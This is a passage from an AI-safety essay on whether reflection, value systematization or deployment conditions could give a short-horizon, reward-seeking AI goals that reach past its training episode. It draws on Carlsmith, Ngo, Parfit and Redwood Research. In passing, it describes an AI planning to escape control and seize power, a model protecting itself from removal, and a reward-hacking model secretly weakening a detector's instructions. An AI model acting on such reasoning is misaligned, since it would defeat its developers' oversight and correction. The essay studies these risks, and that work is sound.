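The reasoning could still end the short horizon if it led the agent to rewrite itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* predicts that causal reasoners will change their decision theory, because they do worse than other reasoners on many problems of this kind. That argument is weaker when the agent cares only about its current episode. By the time it considers the change, its predecessor has already chosen whether to press, so cooperating with later episodes would benefit only its successors. It has a reason to change only if it could gain before the episode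 ends, for instance if it were the hitchhiker and the driver could predict whether it would pay.

An evidential reasoner that knows it cares only about the current episode can't take lengthening its successor's horizon as a sign that its predecessor did the same. If its predecessor had, the agent would have a long horizon itself, so making the change would bring it no good news. Some agents set such knowledge aside and follow whatever policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation, an approach called updateless decision theory. They could refrain from pressing even after seeing what their predecessor did, but they would have little need to change their successors' goals, because successors that reasoned the same way would refrain anyway.

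## Mixed impulses sorted into one goal

The agents considered so far all began with a definite preference, even if a small weight or an odd discount function complicated it. A trained system may not have one. Suppose training has left the coin collector with a set of habits: it moves toward anything that glints, prefers large piles to small ones, and grows restless when it has picked nothing up for a while. These habits earn plenty of reward in ten minutes. When the collector then asks itself what it really wants, it has never had to decide how far ahead it cares.

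A long horizon could first appear in the collector's answer. Reflection would not have overturned an episode-bounded preference, because the collector only behaved as if it had one.

### From habits to a goal

In his report on scheming, Carlsmith describes how a model's motives might start out as a jumble of rules of thumb, vague likes and dislikes, and competing desires, which is enough for good performance through much of training. When the model later tries to make sense of the jumble, it might decide that it wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith says some accounts of AI risk assume a step like this, citing Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky.

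In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he expects the first minds that humans build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that holds a goal. He thinks what such a mind ends up doing will depend on the details of how it reflects and smooths out its internal tensions. By the time it is far more capable than people, he expects it to act as though it had one particular goal and to let no one change that goal. Soares offers this to clear up a misunderstanding, not as an argument. Carlsmith makes the connection to time horizons, which Soares doesn't discuss.

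The connection depends on the claim that goals have no time limit unless something adds one, which Carlsmith gives as a basic reason to expect beyond-episode goals. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do. Without that work, a model may resemble people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or out of their reach, not because they think it matters less. If the collector sums up its habits as "coins are good," it already has a reason to care about coins after minute ten, because that summary includes no time limit.

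Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) gives a more exact account of the sorting. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarians, for example, who care mainly about maximizing welfare, start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but give up many of them for a simpler theory.

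Reflection might lengthen a model's time horizon more easily than training does. Training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step generally has to raise the reward. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family soon, and doubts that any tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him devoted to the far future. But the man could read an argument that persuaded him to adopt very different aims.

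### Whether difficult work requires reflection

An agent could also leave its impulses unsorted and follow whichever is strongest at any given moment. Carlsmith points out that some people are little inclined to systematize their values and still do other intellectual work well, but Soares thinks advanced research is different.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI that learns to imitate Alice, a researcher who studies neural networks by working out what each neuron does. At first the AI can copy her routine of finishing one neuron and starting another. But once Alice has finished them all, she has no routine to follow, so she asks what she was trying to achieve and redesigns the project. An AI that hadn't learned to do this might go back and decode the first neuron again.

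An AI that had learned this habit might ask the same question about its own aims. Soares thinks it is hard to separate adjusting a research plan to fit one's larger goals from adjusting the goals themselves. He also thinks developers couldn't simply switch the habit off, because the AI would need it to make progress on problems unlike those in its training.

Soares was about 85 percent confident that training an AI for such research would make it dangerous unless developers took specific countermeasures. Karnofsky thought this much less likely. He could imagine an AI that did excellent research without reflecting in any way that changed it much. He proposed that Soares should move toward his view if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 was the main contributor to a serious alignment paper and showed few signs of reflecting or reconciling conflicting goals. Someone would have to check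 for those signs as well as judge the paper, because an AI might do first-rate research and reorganize its goals along the way. A later reviewer of the exchange leaned toward Soares on this point, partly because working on alignment had led the reviewer to reflect a lot on values.

An AI may not need a long-term goal of its own to help a person pursue one. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and asks an AI for a plan, one step at a time. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognize good steps but couldn't think of them, and the AI can't seize control of the reward, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that work.

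Carlsmith has since given reflection a larger role. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he argues that people use philosophy to decide how their concepts apply in new situations, and that AIs will have to do a lot of this. He thinks they will need to be able and inclined to do it in ways humans would endorse. This makes it harder to hope that capable AIs will never reflect. Still, an AI can work out whether a misleading silence counts as dishonest without merging everything it values into one goal.

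An AI with unsorted impulses won't necessarily behave badly in new situations, either. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), a response to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carlsmith compares AIs that have a mix of strange drives to image classifiers. Some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool these programs, but the programs can still be reliable enough for practical use. He thinks an AI's motives might be reliable enough in the same way, though he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

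### The human precedent

Humans are the main evidence that sorting mixed impulses can lead to very long horizons. Evolution left people with many drives that often conflict, such as hunger, affection and curiosity. Some people reflected on these drives and concluded that what they really wanted, or what was truly good, required them to look very far ahead. They include longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. A longtermist might reason that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbor's, and that if distance in space makes no difference, distance in time shouldn't either.

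Carlsmith suggests that longtermists began with something like a vague wish to be nice and helpful to the people around them. Others with much the same wish never became longtermists, so the differences that determine who does are probably small. If AIs are similar, it may be hard to predict from a model's early behavior whether it will keep its short horizon on reflection.

Carlsmith thinks the human case shows what could happen but is weak evidence of what will happen. He notes that reflective people often keep short-term aims. People also start with a horizon longer than an episode. They commonly care about the next few decades, and parents want their children to do well after the parents die. Longtermists extended a concern that already reached past their own lives. A collector whose habits all come from ten-minute games has no such concern to extend, unless one is hidden in those habits.

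Ngo observes that people's urge to systematize is strongest in morality and weak in most other areas. Someone who likes both soup and curry, for example, rarely looks for a deeper value behind the two. If the collector's attraction to coins is more like a taste in food than a moral conviction, the collector may never turn it into a principle. Ngo also expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less room and less data to learn from and so depend more on simplification.

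### What there is to sort

Carlsmith doubts that reflection would lead to a beyond-episode goal if most of the model's impulses were aimed at things within the episode. Whether he is right depends on why the impulses were limited to the episode. The collector's attraction to glinting things may have been limited only because the collector never had a chance to affect tomorrow's coins. Other habits may come from the deadline itself. For example, the collector might have learned to stop repairing its tools two minutes before the end and to sell them for a coin in the last minute.

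A toy version of Ngo's trade-off shows why this matters. Suppose the collector chooses the summary G of its impulses that has the lowest value of

C(G) + λ × V(G),

where C(G) is the complexity of the summary, V(G) is the number of existing impulses it overrides, and λ is how much the collector cares about keeping each one. Let "coins before the episode ends" have a complexity of 3 and "coins over all time" a complexity of 2, because it has one condition fewer.

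If the collector has no habits that come from the deadline, neither goal overrides anything. The long-term goal scores 2 and the short-term goal scores 3, so the collector chooses the long-term goal whatever λ is. If it has the two habits involving tools, the long-term goal overrides both, since a collector that cared about later coins would keep its tools and repair them. The long-term goal then scores 2 + 2λ, and the collector chooses it only if λ is below 0.5.

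The numbers are invented, and Ngo says researchers still need better ways to measure simplicity and conservatism in neural networks. But the example partly answers Carlsmith's doubt. A few habits that make sense only because of the deadline might be enough to keep the horizon short, while habits that work well within the episode but would work equally well without a deadline don't help, however many there are.

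Developers could try to create such habits early in training by penalizing the model for giving up current coins for later ones. Carlsmith says they can also penalize reflection that leads the model to neglect reward for the sake of the future. But the model may not reflect until later. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. A model might likewise begin to sort its values only when it reaches a situation unlike any in training, so developers would have had no chance to penalize its conclusions during training.

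Adopting the goal of "coins over all time" also takes more than removing a deadline. The collector has to decide that it cares about the coins rather than about collecting them, and that it wants as many as possible, even though a moderate number might satisfy all its habits. If it concluded instead that it enjoys picking up coins when it sees them, that account of itself would be equally simple, and it might carry on as before.

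Values can narrow as well as broaden, and Ngo calls the narrowing value concretization. An AI that valued resources in general might come to value only money if money was the only resource in its later training. Sorting can also eliminate a value that doesn't fit. Once an agent has brought nine of its ten values under one goal, the tenth makes the set much more complicated, and dropping it is an easy way to simplify. If the collector had nine impulses about its current task and a faint curiosity about the distant future, it might drop the curiosity.

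But AI assistants probably don't start with short-term impulses alone. Carlsmith points out that a company may train a model to be harmless using short conversations and still want it to care about the distant future. For example, the model should refuse to help build a bomb even if it won't go off for ten years. If the model later summed up many such refusals as "avoid causing serious harm, whenever it happens," it would have a beyond-episode goal that fitted its impulses well. This goal would give it less reason to seek power than an ambition to control the future would, because many possible futures contain no disaster that it caused.

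### A time limit or no mention of time

The same refusals could also come from a concern about the act itself. A model might refuse to help build bombs because it won't do that kind of thing, without considering when the bomb would go off. Similarly, the model in Carlsmith's honesty example wants its answer to be honest and cares about nothing that follows. Its concern stays within the episode even without a time limit, whereas a goal of getting coins before minute ten stays within the episode only because of its time limit.

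The time limit is easier to lose. The collector can simplify its goal by deleting "before minute ten" and still have the goal of gathering coins. Carlsmith considers a goal with a time limit very close to the same goal without one. A limit that refers to the end of the training episode may also become unclear once training is over. Ngo makes a similar point about reward, arguing that further systematizing will favor values that are well defined in a broader range of situations. The collector might also come to see the cutoff as arbitrary, which is a separate argument about whether such limits are rational.

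The wish to answer honestly has no time limit to remove. It concerns each answer the model gives, and once the model has given an answer, there is nothing more to do about it. To acquire a beyond-episode goal, the model would have to shift from caring about its own honesty in each answer to caring about how much honesty there is in the world. It could then have a reason to lie now to prevent many lies later. Carlsmith describes an AI that has a slightly wrong idea of honesty, wants to be honest in that sense over all time, and therefore plans to escape human control and seize power.

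People sometimes make this kind of change. A utilitarian may start out believing lying is wrong in itself and end up believing it is wrong only when it reduces welfare. But conservatism should make a model resist this change more strongly than the loss of a time limit, because the new goal can require an act that the model's original impulses opposed. A concern like honesty is therefore more likely than a time limit to survive sorting.

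A model's short horizon is most at risk when its values conflict. For example, an honest answer may be unkind. Ngo notes that people who live by moral rules often have no set way to decide between two that clash. A model with this problem might look for a single value behind both rules. One of Ngo's examples is an AI that turns human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence toward other agents, which has no obvious time limit. But the model could also decide that honesty comes before kindness, which would resolve the conflict without giving it any reason to care about what happens after the conversation.

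## Future-Tuesday indifference and the charge that a time limit is arbitrary

Even if none of its values conflict, the coin collector might come to doubt its deadline. It wants coins in minute ten but doesn't care about identical coins in minute eleven, and it could ask why the cutoff should matter. In a 2026 essay on AIs that seek reward, Anders Cairns Woodruff and Alex Mallen speculate that philosophical reflection might lengthen an AI's horizon. The AI might notice that the distinction between episodes is arbitrary, feel empathy for its other episodes, or become convinced that egoism is untenable. Philosophers have long debated arbitrary distinctions and egoism in humans, and they disagree about whether someone who ignores part of the future is making a mistake.

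### The man who ignores Tuesdays

David Hume held that reasoning deals with beliefs, which can be true or false. A desire can't be false, so he thought it was unreasonable only if it rested on a mistaken belief. Parfit disputed this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary man who cares equally about all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays.

Parfit imagines a man who, when a Tuesday comes, minds pain as much as anyone does. But on any other day, he would rather book an agonizing operation for next Tuesday than a mildly painful one for Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Because he has no false beliefs, Hume's followers have nothing to correct. Parfit still calls him irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

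Parfit objects to treating equally bad pains differently because of where or when they occur, but he has nothing against strange desires in general. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because they like the idea, and calls it an excellent whim. He also doesn't think it's irrational to hate the sound of squeaking chalk.

Another of Parfit's imaginary men cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Many real people care less about pain the further away it is. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that distance is no reason to postpone an ordeal if postponing it makes it worse. But he considers the sharp line at one year harder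 to defend than a gradual decline, since pain in 53 weeks can hardly matter only half as much as pain in 52.

### How far an episode's end resembles a Tuesday

The man with the 12-month cutoff resembles the collector more closely, because the collector also has a single cutoff in the future. The collector's cutoff is even sharper, since it gives no weight at all to later coins.

The collector's time limit, though, could be arbitrary without causing it any trouble by its own standards. The same isn't true of the man's indifference to future Tuesdays. Suppose that on Monday he can book a pain of 10 for Tuesday or a pain of 1 for Wednesday. Tuesday's pain counts for nothing on Monday, so he books Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he would rather switch to Wednesday. On Monday he would therefore accept a pain of almost 1 to make the booking binding. His Monday and Tuesday selves disagree about the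 same two pains, whereas the collector's selves from different episodes never care about the same coin.

Parfit's example also gets much of its force from the fact that agony is bad on any day, whereas the collector cares about coins. Parfit thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. If that is true of gold coins, the criticism applies whether the collector wants them for ten minutes or forever, and the collector might respond by giving up coins altogether. If wanting coins is instead a harmless whim, the deadline may be part of the whim, just as someone could want parsley on the moon this year without wanting it there forever.

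An episode's end may be more than an arbitrary date, since the next episode may bring a new task, an empty memory or a different copy of the model. If the agent regards whoever acts in the next episode as someone else, neglecting the later agent's reward is more like neglecting another person than like being indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit says that caring about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational. But he does think a man is irrational if he gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and refuses to help those a quarter of a mile further away. That man cares about strangers but limits his help by a boundary that has nothing to do with them.

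Whether a time limit is arbitrary depends on what the agent takes itself to be. A reward-seeker that identifies with a single episode can explain why its concern stops there, because it cares about itself and the next episode belongs to someone else. That explanation isn't available to a reward-seeker that identifies with the whole model but still ignores reward in later episodes. The charge of arbitrariness is weakest against an agent that wants to win its current game of chess, because it cares about the game and the game ends.

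If the time limit is arbitrary, the agent can revise it in more than one way. The collector could replace the sudden drop in how much it cares about coins at minute ten with a gradual decline, which Parfit finds easier to defend. Later coins would then have only a little weight, but that can be enough to determine what kind of successor an agent prefers when it gives up nothing by choosing.

### Nagel on reasons across time

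Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) is broader, since it applies to gradual discounting as well as to sharp cutoffs. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) presents the argument as an attack on the theory that an agent's reasons come from its present desires.

Suppose a woman knows in March that she will badly want to be in Lisbon in June, but she doesn't yet care about being there. If only her present desires give her reasons, she has no reason in March to book a ticket, even if tickets will have sold out by June. She might also have a reason to do something today that she knows she will have reason to undo tomorrow. Nagel considers these results absurd. He thinks anyone who accepts them treats their future self as less real than their present one.

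Nagel concluded that reasons are timeless, so if there will be a reason to want something, there is already a reason to promote it. He saw the present as just one time among others, and likewise each of us as just one person among others. On his view, a genuine reason must therefore be able to hold for every agent at every time. MacIntosh observes that this may leave room only for a universal morality.

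A collector that fully accepted Nagel's argument would have a very long horizon but would no longer put coins first. As it is, the collector would sell tools it will need in the next episode to get one coin now. If Nagel is right, its later reason to want coins is already a reason to keep the tools. If it counted its reasons from every future episode this way, it would come to value coins over all time. But the argument would also require it to count everyone else's reasons, including those of people who need the gold for something other than coins.

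Parfit reports that by 1984 Nagel had given up part of this argument and accepted that a reason can hold for one agent without holding for others. *Revisiting Nagel on altruism* (2005) argues that Nagel's original case for altruism fails and that any argument of its kind must fail too. An agent might then keep the half of Nagel's argument that concerns time and drop the half that concerns other people, so that it cared about its whole future but about nobody else.

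### Self-interest as an unstable middle position

Parfit argues against the self-interest theory, on which a rational agent gives equal weight to all parts of its own life but aims only at what is best for itself.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already noticed that an egoist who asks why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness must also explain why he should sacrifice a pleasure now for a greater one later. Sidgwick linked this to Hume's view that the self is only a connected series of experiences. If Hume is right, it is unclear why one part of the series should care more about another part than about someone else's series. Sidgwick rejected Hume's view and did not develop the challenge.

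Parfit's version doesn't depend on any theory of the self. "I" picks out one person among many, much as "now" picks out one time. Someone deciding what to do is asking what they themselves should do now. If they may give special weight to themselves, it seems they may also give special weight to the present. An egoist who defends self-interest against the moralist therefore supplies an argument to someone who cares only about present aims. If the egoist objects that people may not favor the present, it is hard to see why they may favor themselves, and that helps the moralist.

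| View | May an agent favor itself? | May it favor the present? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

The collector values coins equally throughout the ten-minute episode and gives no weight to coins after it. A critic could ask why minute eleven counts for nothing if minute ten counts as much as minute three. In response, the collector might extend its concern to all later coins, but by Parfit's reasoning it would then have to explain why it ignores everyone else. Another critic could ask why, if the collector may ignore minute eleven, it should give up a coin now for two coins in minute nine. In response, the collector might shrink its concern to the coin within reach. Consistency alone doesn't favor either change.

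Parfit thinks caring only about the present moment is absurd. He imagines being in agony that will end for good if he endures it for one more minute. If he presses a button, the agony will stop at once, but it will come back within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about their present state of mind would press the button.

The present-aim theory doesn't have this result, because what a person wants now can concern any time. If a woman wants today to finish a book ten years from now, then under the theory she has a reason to work on it. In the theory's simplest form, the collector isn't making a mistake, since it now wants coins before minute ten and acts on that desire. Parfit prefers a stricter form, on which some desires are irrational in themselves, and his clearest examples are concerns that stop at an arbitrary line. On that version, the collector could be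 right to act on its present aims in general and still be open to criticism for having an aim that stops at minute ten.

### Street's coherent eccentric

Sharon Street defended the man who ignores Tuesdays in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street is a Humean, meaning she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what it values. Her "ideally coherent eccentrics" are agents whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly.

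*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical essay on Street's paper, describes her two readings of Parfit's case. In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight. His earlier self schemes to ensure that his Tuesday self suffers, and his Tuesday self tries to escape. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, which raises the separate question of whether the earlier self is wronging the later one.

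In the other reading, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Because of some strange evolutionary history, his mind goes through a regular cycle, and during the part that happens to fall on Tuesdays, he feels as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. Street argues that once we imagine Indy in detail, he is not so obviously irrational.

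The critic replies that Indy minds his Tuesday pains less because they feel different, which is an ordinary reason, and not because of the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. A fair test needs a man whose pain feels the same every day and who is indifferent to it on Tuesdays just because they are Tuesdays.

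The critic then offers Indy a choice. A machine will either make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, while convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

Indy's excuse doesn't apply to the collector, because coins in minute eleven are exactly like coins in minute ten. Suppose it could have three coins before the deadline, or ten after it with its clock turned back so that the coins would register as on time. If it really has a time limit, it will take the three, which makes it a pure case of the kind the critic wants. But the critic appeals to an intuition about suffering, which may not carry over to coins. The man who picks agony will feel it on Tuesday, while the collector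 can ignore some coins without making anyone worse off.

Someone who shares Street's general outlook could also concede that the critic's man is very strange but deny that he is making a mistake. Street's paper discusses a harder case, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula. The blogger exapologist discussed Street's view with a reader in *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013). The reader took Street to be separating moral reasons from the reasons an agent has overall. If the two are distinct, Caligula's conduct could be immoral even though nothing he values gives him a reason to stop.

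exapologist favors a version of this view that ties reasons to a species. Evolution gave its members certain basic judgments about what matters, and their reasons follow from those judgments. If someone asks why they have these judgments and not others, the only answer is that they are made that way. An argument that moved nearly every human might then have no hold on a creature with a different history, even if both reasoned perfectly.

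### Whether reasoning can supply a new goal

Humeans accept that reasoning can change what an agent does by correcting a false belief, finding a better means or revealing that two preferences contradict each other. But they deny that reasoning alone can give the agent something new to want for its own sake.

MacIntosh lists the conditions that preferences must meet to settle every choice. For instance, the agent must be able to rank all the outcomes, and its preferences must not be circular. The collector meets all these conditions when it ranks outcomes by the number of coins gathered before minute ten, just as it would if it ranked them by coins gathered over all time.

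MacIntosh also works out when such an agent should change its values. It must keep or replace them depending on which makes it more likely to get what it wants. If the choice makes no difference, it may do either. As before, this means the collector may want anything after minute ten.

Nagel would object that this condones selling the next episode's tools for a single coin. MacIntosh's general answer is that a person's present self has reasons too, and that demanding more prudence than present values support would disrespect them. On that view, the collector makes no mistake when it sells the tools.

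Parfit rejects the starting point. He says that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that reasons for acting usually lie in the thing we want rather than in our wanting it. If he helps someone, his reason is that the person needs help. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays knows every ordinary fact about his operation, but on Parfit's view he fails to respond to a reason those facts give him. Parfit later compared recognizing that we have a reason to avoid future agony with recognizing that one plus one is two. Street has answered that things can matter to us, and give us reasons, without mattering independently of anyone's attitudes.

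The two sides disagree about whether the fact that pain will hurt just as much on a future Tuesday gives a reason to avoid it to someone who doesn't care about that pain, or only to people who do. More information won't settle this, because the man in Parfit's example already knows all the relevant facts.

Even if Parfit is right, his view supports a longer horizon only where something after the episode is worth caring about, which plausibly includes future suffering but not future coins. An agent that responded to objective reasons would be more likely to end up caring about people who will be alive next year than about its own supply of coins. People who expect reflection to turn a short-sighted coin collector into a far-sighted one need a different argument, because responding to objective reasons would change the collector's goal as well as its horizon.

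### What an agent ought to conclude and what it would conclude

An agent may have a reason and never act on it. Parfit (2001) distinguishes reasons, which depend on the facts, from rationality, which depends on what someone believes. Someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. Similarly, an agent might have a reason to care about what happens after the episode and rationally ignore it, because none of its beliefs support caring. Predicting that its horizon will widen therefore means assuming that it would find the reason, believe in it and be moved by it. Belief alone might not be enough, since the coherent Caligula might agree that torture is wrong and still not be moved to stop.

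Conversely, an agent might extend its horizon because it dislikes drawing lines it can't justify, even if no objective reason requires it to. Humeans can easily explain this, since the dislike is one of the agent's values and the agent has discovered that its deadline conflicts with that value.

| Where the agent ends up | View of reasons that supports it | What else has to be true of the agent |
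|---|---|---|
| Caring about everyone at all times | Reasons hold for every agent at every time | It recognizes these reasons and they move it |
| Caring about its own whole future | Reasons hold across time but can differ between agents | It regards later episodes as its own |
| Caring only about the present moment | Only the agent's present interests give it reasons | It gives up its concern for the rest of the episode |
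| Keeping its deadline | Reasons depend on what the agent already values | None of its other values counts against the deadline |

The possibilities that Woodruff and Mallen mention therefore rest on different assumptions. An AI that extends its horizon because the line between episodes is arbitrary must either be responding to the kind of reason Parfit believes in or already dislike arbitrary lines. An AI that gives up egoism needs something like Nagel's argument, and it might then put other people's interests ahead of reward in its later episodes. Empathy requires no particular view of reasons, because an AI that came to feel for its other episodes would have a new motive. But it would need some capacity for empathy to begin with, and an AI that wants only reward may not have any.

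The record of human philosophers gives little basis for a confident prediction. Nagel abandoned part of his own argument, and Parfit and Street reached opposite conclusions about the same imaginary man. Carlsmith suggests that someone who tries to bring their moral intuitions under general principles, without believing in an objective ethical truth, could simply stop when the principles lead somewhere uncomfortable. The collector could likewise agree that its deadline is arbitrary and still keep picking up coins until the ten minutes are up.

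## A reward-seeking model in deployment

A reward-seeker's goal is less clearly defined than the coin collector's, because it wants a high score on the current episode and there may be no score once its developers deploy it. Its motives in deployment still matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes a change of goals during deployment as the most plausible way for a current AI to end up consistently working against its developers, though still an unlikely one.

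### What the goal refers to when nobody gives reward

Suppose a model learned to seek reward on programming tasks, where an automatic checker tested its code and turned the results into a number. A company then has it maintain software for a year, and its developers don't train it further.

The model's behavior then depends on exactly what it learned to want. If it wants a high value for the number the training algorithm uses, that number no longer exists. But it may want something one step earlier in the process, such as doing well by the standards of the task. In his January essay for Redwood Research, Mallen counts such models as reward-seekers in a looser sense, and their goal still applies in deployment. OpenAI also defines reward-seeking broadly, to cover a model that has some picture of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Under this definition,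 the grader in deployment can be a monitor. Such a model has something to aim for as long as it believes something is checking its work.

The developers might also keep training the model during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating from new experience, removes the boundary between training and deployment. "Reward on the current episode" would then mean the same thing in deployment as it did in training.

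The difficult case is a model that wants the reward number itself but has good evidence that there isn't one in deployment. Mallen describes two ways it might respond.

### Acting as if still in training

The model might keep acting as though it were in training. However strong the evidence that it isn't, it would work out the most likely way it could still be in training and do what would earn reward there. Mallen calls this "conditioning" on being in training. A model that doesn't condition gives reward less weight as it grows more confident that nobody is training it, so its other motives have more influence on its behavior.

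Let q be the probability the model gives to being in training. Suppose careful work would earn 1 unit of reward in training, while a shortcut would earn none but serve another motive that the model values at 0.05. A model that conditions on being in training compares 1 with 0.05 whatever q is, so it works carefully. A model that doesn't condition compares q with 0.05, so it works carefully when q is 10 percent and takes the shortcut when q is 1 percent.

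Training should somewhat favor conditioning, because a model that wrongly concludes it has left training may slack off and lose reward. But Redwood Research notes that this pressure could be weak. If q never fell below 10 percent during training, the model that doesn't condition never took the shortcut, so there was no behavior to correct. The two models first behave differently in deployment, when the evidence becomes stronger than any they saw in training.

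A model that conditions keeps its short horizon, but it has to imagine the episode. It looks no further ahead than the current change to the code if it imagines a trainer scoring each change, but it can plan for a year if it imagines a single score for the whole year's work. Its training will have taught it what to expect, but those expectations may be a poor guide if no training task resembled the job.

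One researcher who discussed Mallen's essay doubted that models would pay much attention to whether they were deployed. Developers can restrict or withdraw a model without retraining it, so in any setting it is useful for the model to know who is overseeing it and what they can do. A model that thinks this way might stop treating reward as special. Mallen's example is the honest test described earlier, in which the model has always survived by getting high reward but can see that taking the maximum now will lead the developers to remove it. It might find it natural to protect itself, and treat it as a technicality that this removal doesn't work through reward. It would then want to stay in use, a goal that lasts much longer than an episode.

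### When "reward" no longer fits the choice

The other response is to let other motives take over. If the model then mostly wants to do its assigned job, the change may be an improvement. But in his May essay for Redwood Research, Mallen considers a model that can't tell which motives should replace reward-seeking. It sees that its own work has transformed its surroundings, and it knows that its developers don't train deployed models, so it has striking evidence that no reward is coming. It may start to reflect on what to pursue. An intelligent agent that cares about the results of its actions would probably notice how much depends on the answer, and Mallen thinks its reflection could be highly unpredictable.

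Mallen had given a related reason in January. "Reward" is a useful concept for the narrow choices a model faces in training, but it fits much wider ones poorly. He asks how a reward-seeker would view the chance to control the whole reward process, or the stars.

In training, a model acts the same way whether its goal is to get the reward number to its maximum, to keep the number high for as long as possible, or to impress its graders. Once the model controls the reward process, these goals recommend different actions. Under the first goal, the model sets the number in a moment and then has nothing left to do. The second could require holding power indefinitely, and the third requires that graders still exist. The model's horizon therefore depends on which description of its goal it settles on, and training never required it to settle on one.

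This supports the claim that reflection is unpredictable better than the claim that reflection lengthens an agent's time horizon. For the second claim, Mallen relies on a separate argument that even a small long-term goal tends to prevail when an agent's short-term goals give it no preference about its future motives.

The argument also applies only if the model no longer knows what its goal refers to. Such a model can't dismiss the next century as easily as one that is certain it wants reward on this episode and knows when the episode ends.

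### When the episode ends

A model can also be unsure when its episode ends, even if it knows what reward is. It may measure its limit in something other than calendar time, such as clicks or the number of tokens (pieces of text) it reads and writes. Carlsmith points out that developers may pause a training run and restart it later, or a user may wait days before replying, and neither delay would add to the token count.

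Suppose a model has learned that it must finish its work within 100 clicks. In training it makes one click per second, so an episode lasts less than two minutes. In deployment, it has to wait a week for a manager's approval after every ten clicks, so the same 100 clicks take about nine weeks. The model still has the same goal, measured in clicks, but it now has a reason to care about what happens two months from now.

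The budget could also run out sooner than before if the model ran on faster hardware, but the goal would then stay within the original two minutes. The goal extends past them if the budget runs out later. This is one way to understand Carlsmith's view that a mismatch between the model's time and calendar time makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

The limit is even less clear for events that happen after the model stops. With the 100-click limit, the coin collector might use its first 99 clicks to build a machine, then shut down while the machine gathers coins for the next ten years. The hundredth click never happens, so all those coins arrive before it. In training, nothing happened after the collector stopped, so it never had to decide whether such coins count. It might decide only after it learned about calendar time and thought about what its limit meant.

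Carlsmith worries that his own emphasis on episodes may make them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are.

### Whose reward counts

How far a reward-seeker's goal extends also depends on what it considers itself to be. A company may run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy could regard itself as one conversation, as all the copies together, or as every model that has ever had its name. In their 2026 essay, Woodruff and Mallen use this distinction to separate reward-seekers whose goal is limited to the episode from those that seek reward for a larger self.

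In Redwood Research's January essay, Mallen also describes a narrower kind of reward-seeking model, one that seeks only the reward that follows from its current action. If each episode has a single reward at the end, that reward follows from every action in the episode. Such a model then behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode, so training can't favor one over the other.

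The different selves imply different horizons.

| What the model takes itself to be | Reward it seeks | When its concern ends |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | Whatever reward follows from that action | End of the episode |
| The current episode, such as one conversation | The reward for that episode | End of the episode |
| All copies with exactly its weights | Reward for every such copy | Next change to the weights |
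| Every model with its name | Reward for its successors too | When the developers retire the name |

The time horizon in the third row can be shorter than it looks. If the developers update the weights every three days, a model that identifies with its exact weights has at most three days left. It could plan for years only if the weights stayed fixed or if it regarded the updated model as itself.

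The texts a model learns from may give it a wide self before reinforcement learning begins. Woodruff and Mallen add that developers train models to have a consistent character, which could strengthen that wide self. They also cite a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Asked to write instructions for a program that would detect such behavior, it secretly tried to weaken them, though nobody would use the program on that episode. Woodruff and Mallen consider this weak evidence because of how the researchers made the model. As evidence against a wide self, they report that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it partly identified with that conversation.

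### Why training might narrow the goal

Training can distinguish a wide reward-seeker from a bounded one only if a model's actions in one episode affect reward in another. Woodruff and Mallen think training in early 2026 mostly lacked such effects, but they expect these effects to become more common as developers train models to work together.

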